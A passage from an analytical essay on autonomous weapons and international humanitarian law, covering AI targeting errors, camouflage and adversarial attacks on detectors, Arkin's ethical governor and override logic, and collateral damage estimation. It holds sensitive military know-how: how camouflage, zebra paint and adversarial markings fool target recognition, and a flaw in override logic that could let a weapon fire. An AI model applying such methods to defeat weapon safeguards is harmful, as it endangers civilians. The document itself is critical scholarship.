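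A label also doesn't show who is standing nearby. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. These were the first civilian deaths from such a drone that Ukraine had documented, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. Staples (2026) writes in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that the Russians sent the drone to the petrol station and left its software to pick out propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. The drone missed the tanks and hit a wall close to where the three people were sheltering.

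The account comes from one side in the war, but it rests on physical evidence. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, and *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. That is much better evidence of autonomy than a video of a strike. If Staples is right, the recognition may have worked and the drone missed. But the label "propane tank" didn't show whether the tanks supplied an army, which would decide whether they were a lawful target, and it included nothing about the people beside them.

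### When a picture does not show a person's status

People are harder to classify than objects because their legal status depends on what they are doing, and sometimes on whether they can still fight, but a camera records only how they look. Wood says that software can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, but many fighters in civil wars do not wear one.

Civilians lose their protection when they take a direct part in hostilities, which can include acting as a lookout or calling in mortar strikes on a mobile phone. From above, a man directing mortar fire looks just like a man phoning his sister. To tell them apart, the software would need information about whom the man was calling. A sharper camera would not provide it, and more training images would not help much because the engineer who labels them cannot see the difference either.

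Article 50 presumes that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt, whereas λ measures doubt about the picture, so applying the threshold τ is not the same as applying the presumption. A classifier can assign a 99% probability that a man is carrying a rifle when it is still unclear whether he is a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock. The law also sets no numerical limit on doubt, so whoever chooses τ is making a legal judgement, even if it looks like a technical setting.

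Wood suggests a cautious solution. In wars without uniforms, software could treat everyone as a civilian until it detects that they are armed and pointing their weapons at friendly troops or legally protected people. This replaces the legal test with a narrower visual one, so the weapon would not attack lookouts or many bomb-planters. It could also attack such fighters only while they are fighting, so it would be of little use for finding them beforehand. Wood accepts that when nobody is fighting, it is practically impossible for a machine to tell fighters from civilians, but he points out that human soldiers have the same difficulty.

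Software can also misread the objects in people's hands. Wood imagines an attack on an enemy command centre where five to ten civilians work. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them, but it would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Critics would say that the drone breaches the rule of distinction because it singles out cleaners and secretaries, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that the rule governs attacks rather than weapons, and that the commander is attacking the command centre either way. He concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that choosing the bomb would normally be illegal because it kills more civilians.

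This argument is persuasive for that building, where the drone replaces a lawful bomb. It does not apply to the crowd of 1,000 people, since nobody could lawfully bomb the whole crowd to kill 20 fighters. The commander would have no building to aim at, so the classifier's flags alone would determine which people were attacked.

Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty seconds to comply* that robots will struggle to recognise surrender, because they cannot easily form an accurate model of the world from their sensors and because the signals depend on context. Wood answers that the law requires soldiers to make their surrender clear, so a weapon does not have to infer their intentions, and that software can learn patterns such as raised hands or a white flag. He cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns have long been able to recognise several signs of surrender. Wood is right about the legal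 standard, but recognising surrender is easier for a fixed gun that watches one strip of ground than for a drone above a smoky trench, where someone with a raised arm may be surrendering, waving to a friend or throwing a grenade. Someone may also surrender after the weapon has begun its dive, so it has to keep checking and be able to break off the attack.

It is even harder to recognize when wounds have put a soldier out of the fight. A motionless soldier may be asleep and therefore a lawful target, or unconscious and therefore protected. Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. Wood interprets this phrase using a rule from the trials after the Second World War that courts should judge soldiers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench therefore has to notice more than a pilot flying over it.

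Applied to machines, this standard would mean that the user of a weapon with poor sensors owes the wounded less, so an army could reduce its duties by buying worse sensors. Wood limits this problem in two ways. First, he says that a weapon's limitations restrict where commanders may use it. Second, he argues that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy soldier would break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Such a weapon would need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or its users would have to restrict it to single strikes that cannot hit people wounded in a first attack.

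### Snow, branches and zebra stripes

In practice, the error rates assumed fixed so far change with the weather, the angle of view and the enemy's efforts to hide. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, some of it in snow or rain. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not determine whether a vehicle was military, let alone whose it was.

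The study scores detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more objects, gives fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more accurately. No detector scored above 10 on aerial views of small objects, defined as those covering less than about 32 by 32 pixels. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities raised the best score for aerial views from 18.7 to 27.1 on a more lenient version of the measure, but the best score for ground views fell from 29.7 to 21.9.

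None of the detectors had trained on the military footage, so these results do not show what an army can achieve with its own data. The scoring was also sometimes harsh, since a detector could lose points for drawing a box that left out a tank's barrel. Still, Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images remains crucial, and such images are scarce.

Training on military images does not solve the problem if the enemy changes its appearance. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its average precision was 86.6 on similar pictures and 56.8 on pictures of vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage fabric. Most of the camouflage pictures were close-ups in which the vehicle remained clearly visible. The detector's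 main difficulty was telling similar types apart, which in a war could mean confusing a Russian T-90 tank with a German Leopard 2.

The researchers then used an AI image editor to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9 without hurting performance on the others. Even pasting black bars over the pictures raised it to 62.6. But the editor had apparently been trained on few pictures of the special fabric, and its imitation did not help the detector with that camouflage until the researchers gave the editor 14 examples. This approach therefore works best for disguises that someone has already seen. The experiment used one detector and 303 camouflaged test pictures, all of military vehicles, so it does not show whether a detector that has learned to find tanks under branches will also flag more tractors under branches.

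Armies also invent new disguises. Photographs that appeared in June 2026 show Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes and swirling patterns. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains that recognition models learn to associate shapes, textures and markings with types of target, and that Russian vehicles tend to have similar markings. Todd Humphreys says in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that training data are unlikely to include zebra-striped trucks. The photographs do not show whether the stripes work. If they do, the effect may not last, because Ukraine can add the photographs to its training data and few civilians drive trucks painted this way.

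*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more optimistic view of the software and credits it with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. But it says the models need continuous updates with real-world data, and it puts the average range of target recognition at 1 km in combat, compared with up to 2 km in the best conditions.

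Some changes in how a weapon performs are unintended. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose designers train it on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment improves its results there but may worsen them in the tropics, where the designers don't test it.

A disguise that makes the software overlook a truck does not directly endanger civilians, but the commander's response can. If the commander lowers the threshold τ to catch disguised trucks, the weapon will also flag more vehicles that merely resemble them.

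### Software that can only hold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a "minimally-just" design in which people choose the target through the usual procedures and the weapon's software looks only for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and signs of surrender. If the software finds one that the targeting staff did not expect, the weapon abandons the attack and follows a preset failsafe. Galliott and Scholz contrast this with Arkin's design, which has to reason about everything that is permissible, including proportionality, and so has more chances to introduce fatal errors.

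With this smaller job, a false alarm cancels a strike, whereas in the crowd example it put a civilian in danger. A missed red cross leaves the patients no worse off than if the weapon had no such software. This is the best argument for the proposal, but it assumes that people keep checking targets as carefully as before. Galliott and Scholz warn that operators who rely on more ambitious systems may lose their own skill at moral decisions. An officer who trusts the weapon to spot hospitals could become careless in the same way.

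One worry is that enemies will paint red crosses on their trucks. Galliott and Scholz reply that the Red Cross could help to identify false emblems and that the software reacts only to *unexpected* symbols. Once the targeting staff know that an emblem is false, they can list it as expected. This works against false emblems, but an officer who wants to bomb a real hospital can override its protection just by listing its emblem the same way. In *Interpreting the Signs*, Guha and Galliott (2021) later proposed marking protected sites with QR codes and using blockchain technology. If the records tied each code to one location, a copy on a moving truck would be easy to detect.

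A subtler attack uses paint that people barely notice but that changes the software's answer. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers put marks that looked like ordinary wear on a stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45-mph speed limit sign every time. Someone could use the same method to hide a real red cross from a weapon, or to paint one that only a weapon would detect. Galliott and Scholz respond that the experiment used neatly cropped pictures of the sign. When another team used a system that first had to find the sign in the scene, it read the sign correctly every time. They admit that more research is needed. The camouflage results from Stein and colleagues suggest that mud or a fallen branch might also hide an emblem accidentally.

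They are less convincing about damage to the weapon. They argue that people who shoot at the weapon's sensor in self-defence are not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the protective software is unnecessary. But soldiers beside a hospital may fire at the incoming missile, and the patients inside have done nothing. Designers would have to decide what a weapon should do when its sensor stops working. If it broke off the attack, every defender would have a reason to shoot at its camera.

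Galliott and Scholz also want governments to publish the code and training images, so that poorer states can afford the software and researchers can find its weaknesses. This would also help forgers, who could test a fake emblem until it fooled the software. For software that can only hold fire, that risk may be acceptable, because a successful forgery usually saves a military target rather than killing a civilian. A forger who learned how to hide real emblems from the software would be more dangerous.

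But most civilians carry no emblem, and their houses aren't on any list of protected sites. In the crowd of 1,000 people, the software might save a medic wearing an armband and anyone with their hands up. Everyone else's safety would depend, as it does now, on how carefully someone had chosen the target.

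## Encoding rules of war and orders in an ethical governor

Ronald Arkin tried to encode much more of the law than Galliott and Scholz, who leave almost all of it to people and give the software one narrow task. In 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype "ethical governor" at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with money from the US Army Research Office. An ethical governor is software that checks each lethal action a robot proposes against encoded rules and blocks any action that breaks them. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe limits.

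### Between the proposal and the trigger

A program called the behavioural controller steers the robot, reacts to its sensors and proposes actions. The governor sits between this controller and the actuators, the parts that move the robot and release its weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) formally requires that no proposed lethal response ρ reach the actuators if it belongs to *U*, the set of all unethical lethal responses. The governor can let ρ through, or replace it with an acceptable alternative or the null response ø, which means doing nothing.

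This separation is convenient for engineers because the controller does not have to account for the law (in the demonstrations it proposed attacking every enemy it identified), and people can read and correct the rules without changing the code that flies the aircraft. In *Ronald C. Arkin*, a review of Arkin's 2009 book, Park contrasts the governor with "ethical behavioral control", another component Arkin planned, which would keep the controller from proposing unethical actions.

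Arkin's team stored each rule as a record called a constraint. The record for cultural property looks like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (the alternative is an obligation) |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Text that forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
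| Classification | A heading such as distinction or proportionality, which only affects the order of checking |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The type, the active flag and the logical form determine whether the robot may fire. The descriptions let operators read why a strike failed the check.

The governor keeps these records in two stores. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions from IHL, which rarely change, and editing them requires permission from two people. Short-term memory holds the ROE for the current mission, which include both prohibitions and obligations. An obligation is an order to attack something, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".

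When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into short statements, such as "target is within the kill zone", and posts them on a shared "blackboard". It then compares these statements with every active constraint. The procedure runs only while people have authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. It has four steps:

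1. The target must be "sufficiently discriminated", meaning that the perception software's certainty has reached the preset threshold.
2. Every prohibition must come out false. If even one is true, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the rule responsible, so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot tells friendly forces to take the person prisoner.
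3. At least one obligation must come out true. Otherwise the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. The software looks for a way of attacking that keeps civilian harm acceptable for a target of that importance. If it finds none, the robot does not attack.

With *D* for successful discrimination, *F* for the prohibitions, *O* for the obligations and *R* for an acceptable result in the last step, the robot may fire only if

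*D* ∧ ¬*F*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*F*ₘ ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *R*

A single true prohibition makes the whole expression false, so no order can outweigh the encoded law.

A governor that contained only the law would let the controller strike every lawful target it found, as Shany and Shereshevsky fear. As a third step, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan's *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* therefore requires that the mission's ROE also call for the attack. This partly addresses that fear, but once an order covers a target and the harm to civilians is acceptable, nothing in the formula lets the robot spare the target. It would spare the soldier Orwell declined to shoot, who was holding up his trousers, only if nobody had ordered attacks on lone soldiers.

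Missing information also affects prohibitions and obligations differently. If no order covers a target, no obligation is true and the robot holds fire. But if the map omits a cemetery, nothing posts "near a cultural landmark" on the blackboard, so the prohibition is presumably false and the attack passes that check. Under IHL, by contrast, Article 52 of Additional Protocol I presumes that a place of worship or a school is not serving a military purpose when there is doubt. Designers could copy this presumption by requiring positive evidence that no protected site is nearby, though a robot with poor maps would then seldom fire.

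### Soldiers at a funeral

In the best-known demonstration, a simulated drone flies a set route over an area with two kill zones. It may attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but the ROE forbid attacks outside those zones. In the first zone it detects enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the controller proposes an attack.

The governor posts four statements on the blackboard: the target is in the kill zone, the software has identified it, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The second and fourth statements make the cultural property rule true. The scenario ends when the governor blocks the attack and reports the rule to the human commander. Arkin's team based the scenario loosely on a real case from September 2006, when the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined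 to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

Arkin and colleagues write that the law of war required this restraint, which seems to overstate the law. IHL protects cultural property, but enemy soldiers do not gain protection by standing next to it, and an ordinary graveyard may not legally count as cultural property. The record's full description forbids attacks on cultural property, while its logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near a cultural landmark, and somebody has to decide how many metres count as "near". The broader rule is sensible, and a cautious commander might put it in the ROE. But the programmers stored it as law, so a commander who wanted to relax it for one mission would need a second person to help make the change.

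Arkin's team reported two simulated missions in detail, this one and an attack on a convoy near a hospital, using hypothetical numbers for the weapons and for acceptable harm. The simulations showed that the logic works as written when the statements on the blackboard are true. The team gave no error rates, so the work doesn't show how often a governor would allow an unlawful attack or block a lawful one. They also assumed that software could identify targets accurately, which they acknowledged was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

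### The operator's signature

Sparrow had argued that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because somebody must be responsible for any war crime, and it would be unjust to blame a commander for what such a machine did. Arkin and colleagues disagree. They think people can settle responsibility by explicitly accepting it beforehand, and they designed a "responsibility advisor" to obtain that acceptance.

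Before a mission, the operator enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training. The software checks these details and lists the missions that a commander has approved. It then presents the mission's obligations one at a time, each with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each obligation. Next, it shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

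To test the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user and tried to set up two missions. One was the cemetery mission, and the other was based on video of an Apache helicopter crew who shot three insurgents and were then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both cases. This tested only whether the right text appears on the screen, and the researchers planned further experiments on whether operators who read such text obey the law more often.

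Whether a signature answers Sparrow's objection depends on what the signer could have known. Arkin and colleagues say that a robot's beliefs can be inspected, so responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. But they exclude robots that learn, and today's target recognition software learns. An operator can read every rule in the governor and still be unable to foresee that the software will mistake a mop for a rifle. The signature then identifies someone to blame without giving that person more control over the outcome.

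The advisor also handles overrides. Two people, ideally the operator and a superior, must send separate authorisations to fire when the governor forbids it. The operator sees each rule that the shot would break and must acknowledge it, and the system notifies military lawyers and "International Authorities". The operator can stop a permitted attack immediately, without anyone else's authorisation. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to omit the override that allows firing, so that the system could err only by holding fire.

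Both overrides work through one variable, permission to fire, which the software calculates with an "exclusive or":

| Governor permits fire | Operator overrides | Weapon can fire |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Taken literally, this table could let the weapon fire because of an override meant to stop it. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the weapon, which moves the system to the bottom row. The soldiers then raise their hands, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still set, the system is now in the second row and the weapon can fire. The designers could easily prevent this by using separate switches for stopping and firing, or by clearing the override whenever the governor's setting changes. Still, the table suggests that even a governor made of simple logic needs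 testing as a whole, in sequences of events as well as in single moments.

### A running total called "guilt"

The governor acts before an attack, and another component, the "ethical adaptor", acts afterwards. The adaptor takes weapons away from a robot whose attacks have done more harm than expected. Arkin and colleagues modelled it on guilt, which people feel after causing harm and which leads them to change their behaviour. They do not suggest that the robot feels anything, and its "guilt" is a number that can only rise during a mission.

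After each attack, the robot estimates the actual damage from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. The guilt it adds is

*a* (*σ*₁*n*₁ + *σ*₂*n*₂ + *σ*₃*n*₃ + *σ*₄*n*₄ + *c* − *θ*)

The *n* terms measure four kinds of harm and the *σ* terms are their weights. The operator's criticism enters as *c*, *θ* is a threshold set for each robot, and *a* shrinks the total for important missions: it is 1 at low importance, 0.75 at medium and 0.5 at high. In the demonstration the weights were:

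| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allowed | 25 |

In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter carrying guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols between two kill zones on a mission of medium importance. It predicts no civilian harm and bombs an enemy unit. Ground forces then find two dead noncombatants, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged building. The designers count each underestimate as one unit, so the guilt, leaving out *c* and *θ*, is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. This exceeds the limit for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with a Hellfire and kills more noncombatants than it predicted, and its guilt reaches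 the maximum of 100. It can then only observe until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission.

The researchers chose these numbers arbitrarily and call them placeholders, but the numbers still show what the formula rewards. A death that the robot predicted, and that the target's importance allowed, adds only 0.75 points. At that rate the helicopter could kill 133 noncombatants and still be just short of 100 points. So the adaptor mostly penalises bad forecasts. That is reasonable, because a robot that underestimates harm twice in a row probably has a faulty estimator and should not be dropping bombs. The factor *a*, which reduces the penalty on important missions, is harder to defend, because a bad forecast is just as much a sign of a faulty estimator when the target matters more.

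The adaptor also depends on somebody counting the dead. If ground forces had not been nearby, the helicopter might have failed to detect the two bodies and kept the use of its bombs.

### Orders that change with the mission

Officers rewrite rules of engagement (ROE) for every operation. Marcin Marcinko, a lawyer at Jagiellonian University, explains in the papers of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) that ROE combine political aims, legal limits and military needs, and take account of the kind of conflict. In a civil war, for instance, the aim may be to win over the population rather than destroy the enemy's forces, which calls for stricter ROE.

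The governor handles this sort of change well, because officers can load a new set of constraints before each mission and switch individual ones on or off. Changes during a mission are harder. Suppose a ceasefire starts at noon while the enemy is jamming the drone's radio. The order to engage convoys is still active, so the drone can attack one at 12:05. A simple remedy is to give every obligation an expiry time, since the governor permits no attack without an obligation. If the drone had received no new orders by noon, it would then have none left to carry out. This would work for a planned ceasefire, but not for one that nobody expected when the drone took off.

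Vague wording is a harder problem. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) quotes US rules on self-defence that allow force to exceed the intensity of a hostile act, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed "what is required". A programmer cannot express "what is required" as a logical form. Marcinko points out that although rules of engagement (ROE) sound categorical, they often leave soldiers to choose a response using their knowledge, experience and intuition. Whoever translates ROE for a governor has to make those choices in advance. Arkin and colleagues therefore hold both whoever writes the ROE and whoever translates them responsible. They note that badly worded or explained ROE have already contributed to soldiers' deaths and violations of the law.

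Marcinko asks, but does not settle, whether autonomous weapons need ROE separate from those of the soldiers beside them. Boddens Hosang, an official at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, thinks that the classic system can handle autonomous weapons but that armed forces may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for particular weapons. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy focuses on operators. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that ROE set the zones and tasks for which they may use AI, the form of human control, and the events that require them to call a superior or a lawyer. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* likewise makes those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon responsible for following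 ROE.

Armed forces that use governors will probably need separate rules of engagement (ROE) for soldiers and robots, and the two may come to differ. At a checkpoint, for example, the ROE might let soldiers fire on vehicles that show hostile intent. A programmer might translate this for the robot next to them as "any vehicle that passes the second barrier at more than 40 kilometres per hour after a warning". Suppose a car comes through at 60 with a woman in labour in the back seat and her husband waving a white shirt out of the window. The soldiers and the robot are under the same order, but only the soldiers can take the shirt into account. Separate ROE for the robot would at least let commanders see the difference, and they might then decide to keep it away from checkpoints.

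Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School write ethical constraints into the mission orders of unmanned vessels and try to catch some mistakes in those orders before launch (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2017, *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Unmanned Systems*). Each mission is a finite state machine, a fixed set of phases with specified moves between them, so people can test every path in advance. Software then uses description logic, a formal language for defining categories and their relationships, to check that the orders are complete and include ethical constraints where appropriate. The researchers compare this check to senior officers' review of written orders, but a person still has to judge whthe constraints are wise.

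### Schieman's objections

Arkin and colleagues consider first-order predicate logic sufficient for the governor because, in their view, the law and the ROE state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. Kevin Schieman, who teaches at West Point, disputes this in *LAWS and the Law* (2024). He grants that if weapons followed the law better than soldiers do, that would be a good moral reason to adopt them. But he argues that following the law is much harder than it looks, because people do it without noticing how.

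Legal rules are hard to encode partly because they differ in kind. Some forbid, some require and some permit, and they range from very concrete to very abstract. Computer commands are at the concrete end, since anyone who understands one knows exactly how to apply it. Moral rules such as "treat people with respect" are near the abstract end and cover countless situations. Legal rules fall at various points between the two. The governor's format of prohibitions and obligations suits "do not attack outside the kill zone" quite well. It suits a duty to take precautions much less well, because that duty concerns how people plan an attack as well as whether a shot is allowed.

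Another difficulty is that the rules contain words whose meaning is disputed. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air, and Schieman observes that the rule's whole effect depends on the word "reasonable". The rule is very restrictive if the standard is high and almost empty if it is low, and communities may differ over which standard to apply. Even lawyers who work with these concepts disagree. Sarah Knuckey, one of two legal experts whose comments accompany Park's review, mentions a decade of heated debate about distinction and direct participation in hostilities. The other, Philip Alston, thinks reducing the law of war to programmable formulae is far more problematic than Arkin suggests.

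The last difficulty, which Schieman calls global reasoning, is that rules rarely apply one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which nobody could learn from that sentence alone. Rules may also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross. In recent counter-insurgencies, rules of engagement often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles even when these seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Given an unmarked car, a governor with both rules would evaluate the red cross prohibition as false and the order to engage as true. It would then approve the attack without taking into account why the law protects ambulances.

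The best reply to Schieman, which he raises himself and partly accepts, is that a weapon's behaviour only has to match what the law requires, even if the weapon isn't following the law. If software trained on examples of lawful conduct reliably spared civilians, its lack of any concept of law would not make them worse off. Schieman answers that such software might learn only something close to the rule. The law always forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but the software might avoid attacking them only in circumstances like those in its training data, and nobody could tell by inspecting it which rule it had learned. He adds that trained systems do badly in unfamiliar situations.

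The reply seems right about what the law demands. IHL's duties fall on people, so a missile need not "follow" the law as long as its users can foresee what it will do. Schieman's worry about unfamiliar situations still applies, because users cannot foresee behaviour that changes unpredictably when conditions change. But it is also an objection to explicit rules. Even if Arkin's governor contained the categorical rule "never attack a civilian", learned software would still have to decide who counts as a civilian, and its mistakes could lead the governor to permit attacks that the rule forbids.

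Language models have weakened Schieman's point about words, though by less than their test scores suggest. Johns and colleagues gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US texts on the law of war, ROE and military ethics. Reported average scores ranged from about 81% to 95%, and current models would probably do better, since most of those tested were small or already old. In one question, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules of proportionality and precautions, while the wrong answers claim that any civilian death makes an attack unlawful or that civilians have no protection at all. A model can choose correctly by recognising the rules. It doesn't have to determine whether 15 deaths would be excessive in this case, which is where Schieman's difficulty begins.

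### Later governors

Other researchers have kept Arkin's basic arrangement, in which one component proposes actions and another checks them, but changed how the check works. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces how this work developed. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" that simulates the likely results of each possible action and filters out unacceptable actions. Louise Dennis and colleagues then developed ways to verify such governors formally, by proving mathematically that the decision logic has certain properties. These proofs do not establish whether the robot's information is true.

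GRACE is the most developed of the recent designs. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) divides an AI agent into three modules. A moral module uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to work out which broad types of action are acceptable. A decision-making module, which can contain almost any AI system, chooses the most effective specific action of an acceptable type. A guard then stops any action that does not fit those types. Unlike the behavioural controller in Arkin's demonstrations, the decision-making module receives the moral module's conclusions before it chooses.

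Jahn and colleagues agree with Schieman's complaint that people can seldom write down in advance all the rules a complex situation needs, so they add a "moral advisor" to GRACE, such as a person or a committee, who comments on individual cases. The advisor tells the system when an action was wrong, why, and what it should have done, and the moral module adds to its reasons accordingly. Their example is a therapy chatbot that must respect a patient's confidentiality but step in when the patient is at risk of self-harm. For a weapon, the corrections would have to come from simulations or from past attacks carried out by people, because learning from its own mistakes would mean learning from deaths it had caused. Lawyers would also have to approve each change, or the encoded law could shift gradually without anyone deciding that it should.

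The guard also has a difficult task, which is to determine whether a specific action belongs to a permitted type. Jahn and colleagues borrow an illustration from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the same movement can be described as "moving one's finger", "pulling the trigger" or "committing murder". If the moral module permits "destroy the radar", the guard must determine whether releasing this missile now would count as destroying the radar or as killing the family who have just walked up to it. This is again the problem of distinction, which better logic does not solve.

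Several other designs from 2026 address narrower weaknesses. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) enforces social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules on an assistive robot at runtime. The rules are designed to be easy to modify, which would also suit ROE. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) controls a robot arm by combining a neural network's estimate of ethical risk with symbolic obligations and an override. The learned estimate may cope better with situations that no rule covers, but it is harder to inspect. *Mechanical Conscience* judges whole courses of behaviour and keeps a running measure of deviation, called "mechanical guilt", which it presents as an advance on governors that judge single actions. Arkin's adaptor already kept a running total, but only of the harm done by attacks, so a drone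 that repeatedly came close to breaking a rule without hurting anyone would not have raised it.

A robot arm, an assistive robot and a therapy chatbot work in easier conditions than a weapon on a battlefield, where the enemy also tries to deceive the system. Arkin has meanwhile turned from governing weapons to assessing them. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes an "ethics knowledge graph", then still under development, that encodes the law of war and ROE. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work. The graph starts from the claim that a weapon acts ethically and divides it into smaller claims until testers can check each one by observation. The worked example is the 2009 scenario of the convoy near the hospital. Here the encoded rules help people judge before deployment whether the drone can be trusted to attack, rather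 than blocking the attack themselves.

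## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Most of the governor's checks concern facts, such as whether the target is inside the kill zone. Its last check is for proportionality, which requires somebody to forecast how much the attack will harm civilians and then judge whether that harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

Gillard (2018), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, separates estimating the harm from weighing it. The attacker first works out what harm the attack would foreseeably cause, including injury, disease, damage to the natural environment and, in principle, mental harm, though that is hard to measure. The attacker then decides how much weight to give the harm and compares it with the weight of the expected advantage.

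If analysts regularly predict 12 civilian deaths from strikes that kill 60 civilians, their forecasting method is bad and they can improve it. But casualty counts can't settle whether 12 deaths are too many for destroying one enemy headquarters, because that is a value judgement.

### Forecasting the harm

Armed forces call the forecast a collateral damage estimate. The French military's doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its method as a tool to help the decision-maker weigh the risk to civilians against the military advantage. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires commanders to apply the US method when they evaluate proportionality.

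The method has five levels. Analysts start with a crude check for civilian buildings near the target and go on to finer checks only if they find some. At the higher levels they consider particular weapons and ways to limit the blast. Training slides by Van Hoofstat (2017) illustrate this with distances that shrink from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4. If civilians are still at risk after that, the analysts estimate casualties at level 5. In simplified form, the calculation for each building is

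*N* = *A* × *d* × *c*

where *A* is the floor area the weapon affects, *d* is the number of people per unit of area, and *c* is a casualty factor that depends on the weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb affects 1,000 square metres of an office building that holds five people per 100 square metres by day. If *c* is 0.4, the estimate is 20 casualties. If only two people are on those floors at night, it falls to 0.8.

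The time of day can matter more than the choice of bomb. One of Van Hoofstat's sample targets, a headquarters, has the casualty estimate "D:250, N:12", apparently meaning 250 by day and 12 by night, and the instruction "Night time attack only". Waiting until dark would reduce the expected casualties by 95%.

The accuracy of such estimates is unclear. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, told the trade publication Defense Daily that the US military never compares the number of deaths it anticipates with the number that occur. When he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, his team used old census figures. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it is generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool, because so many other things influence civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. Lewis seems right, because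 analysts can test a forecast without isolating the tool's effect. If 100 strikes forecast to kill two civilians each kill 500 in total, the forecasts are too low, whatever the reason.

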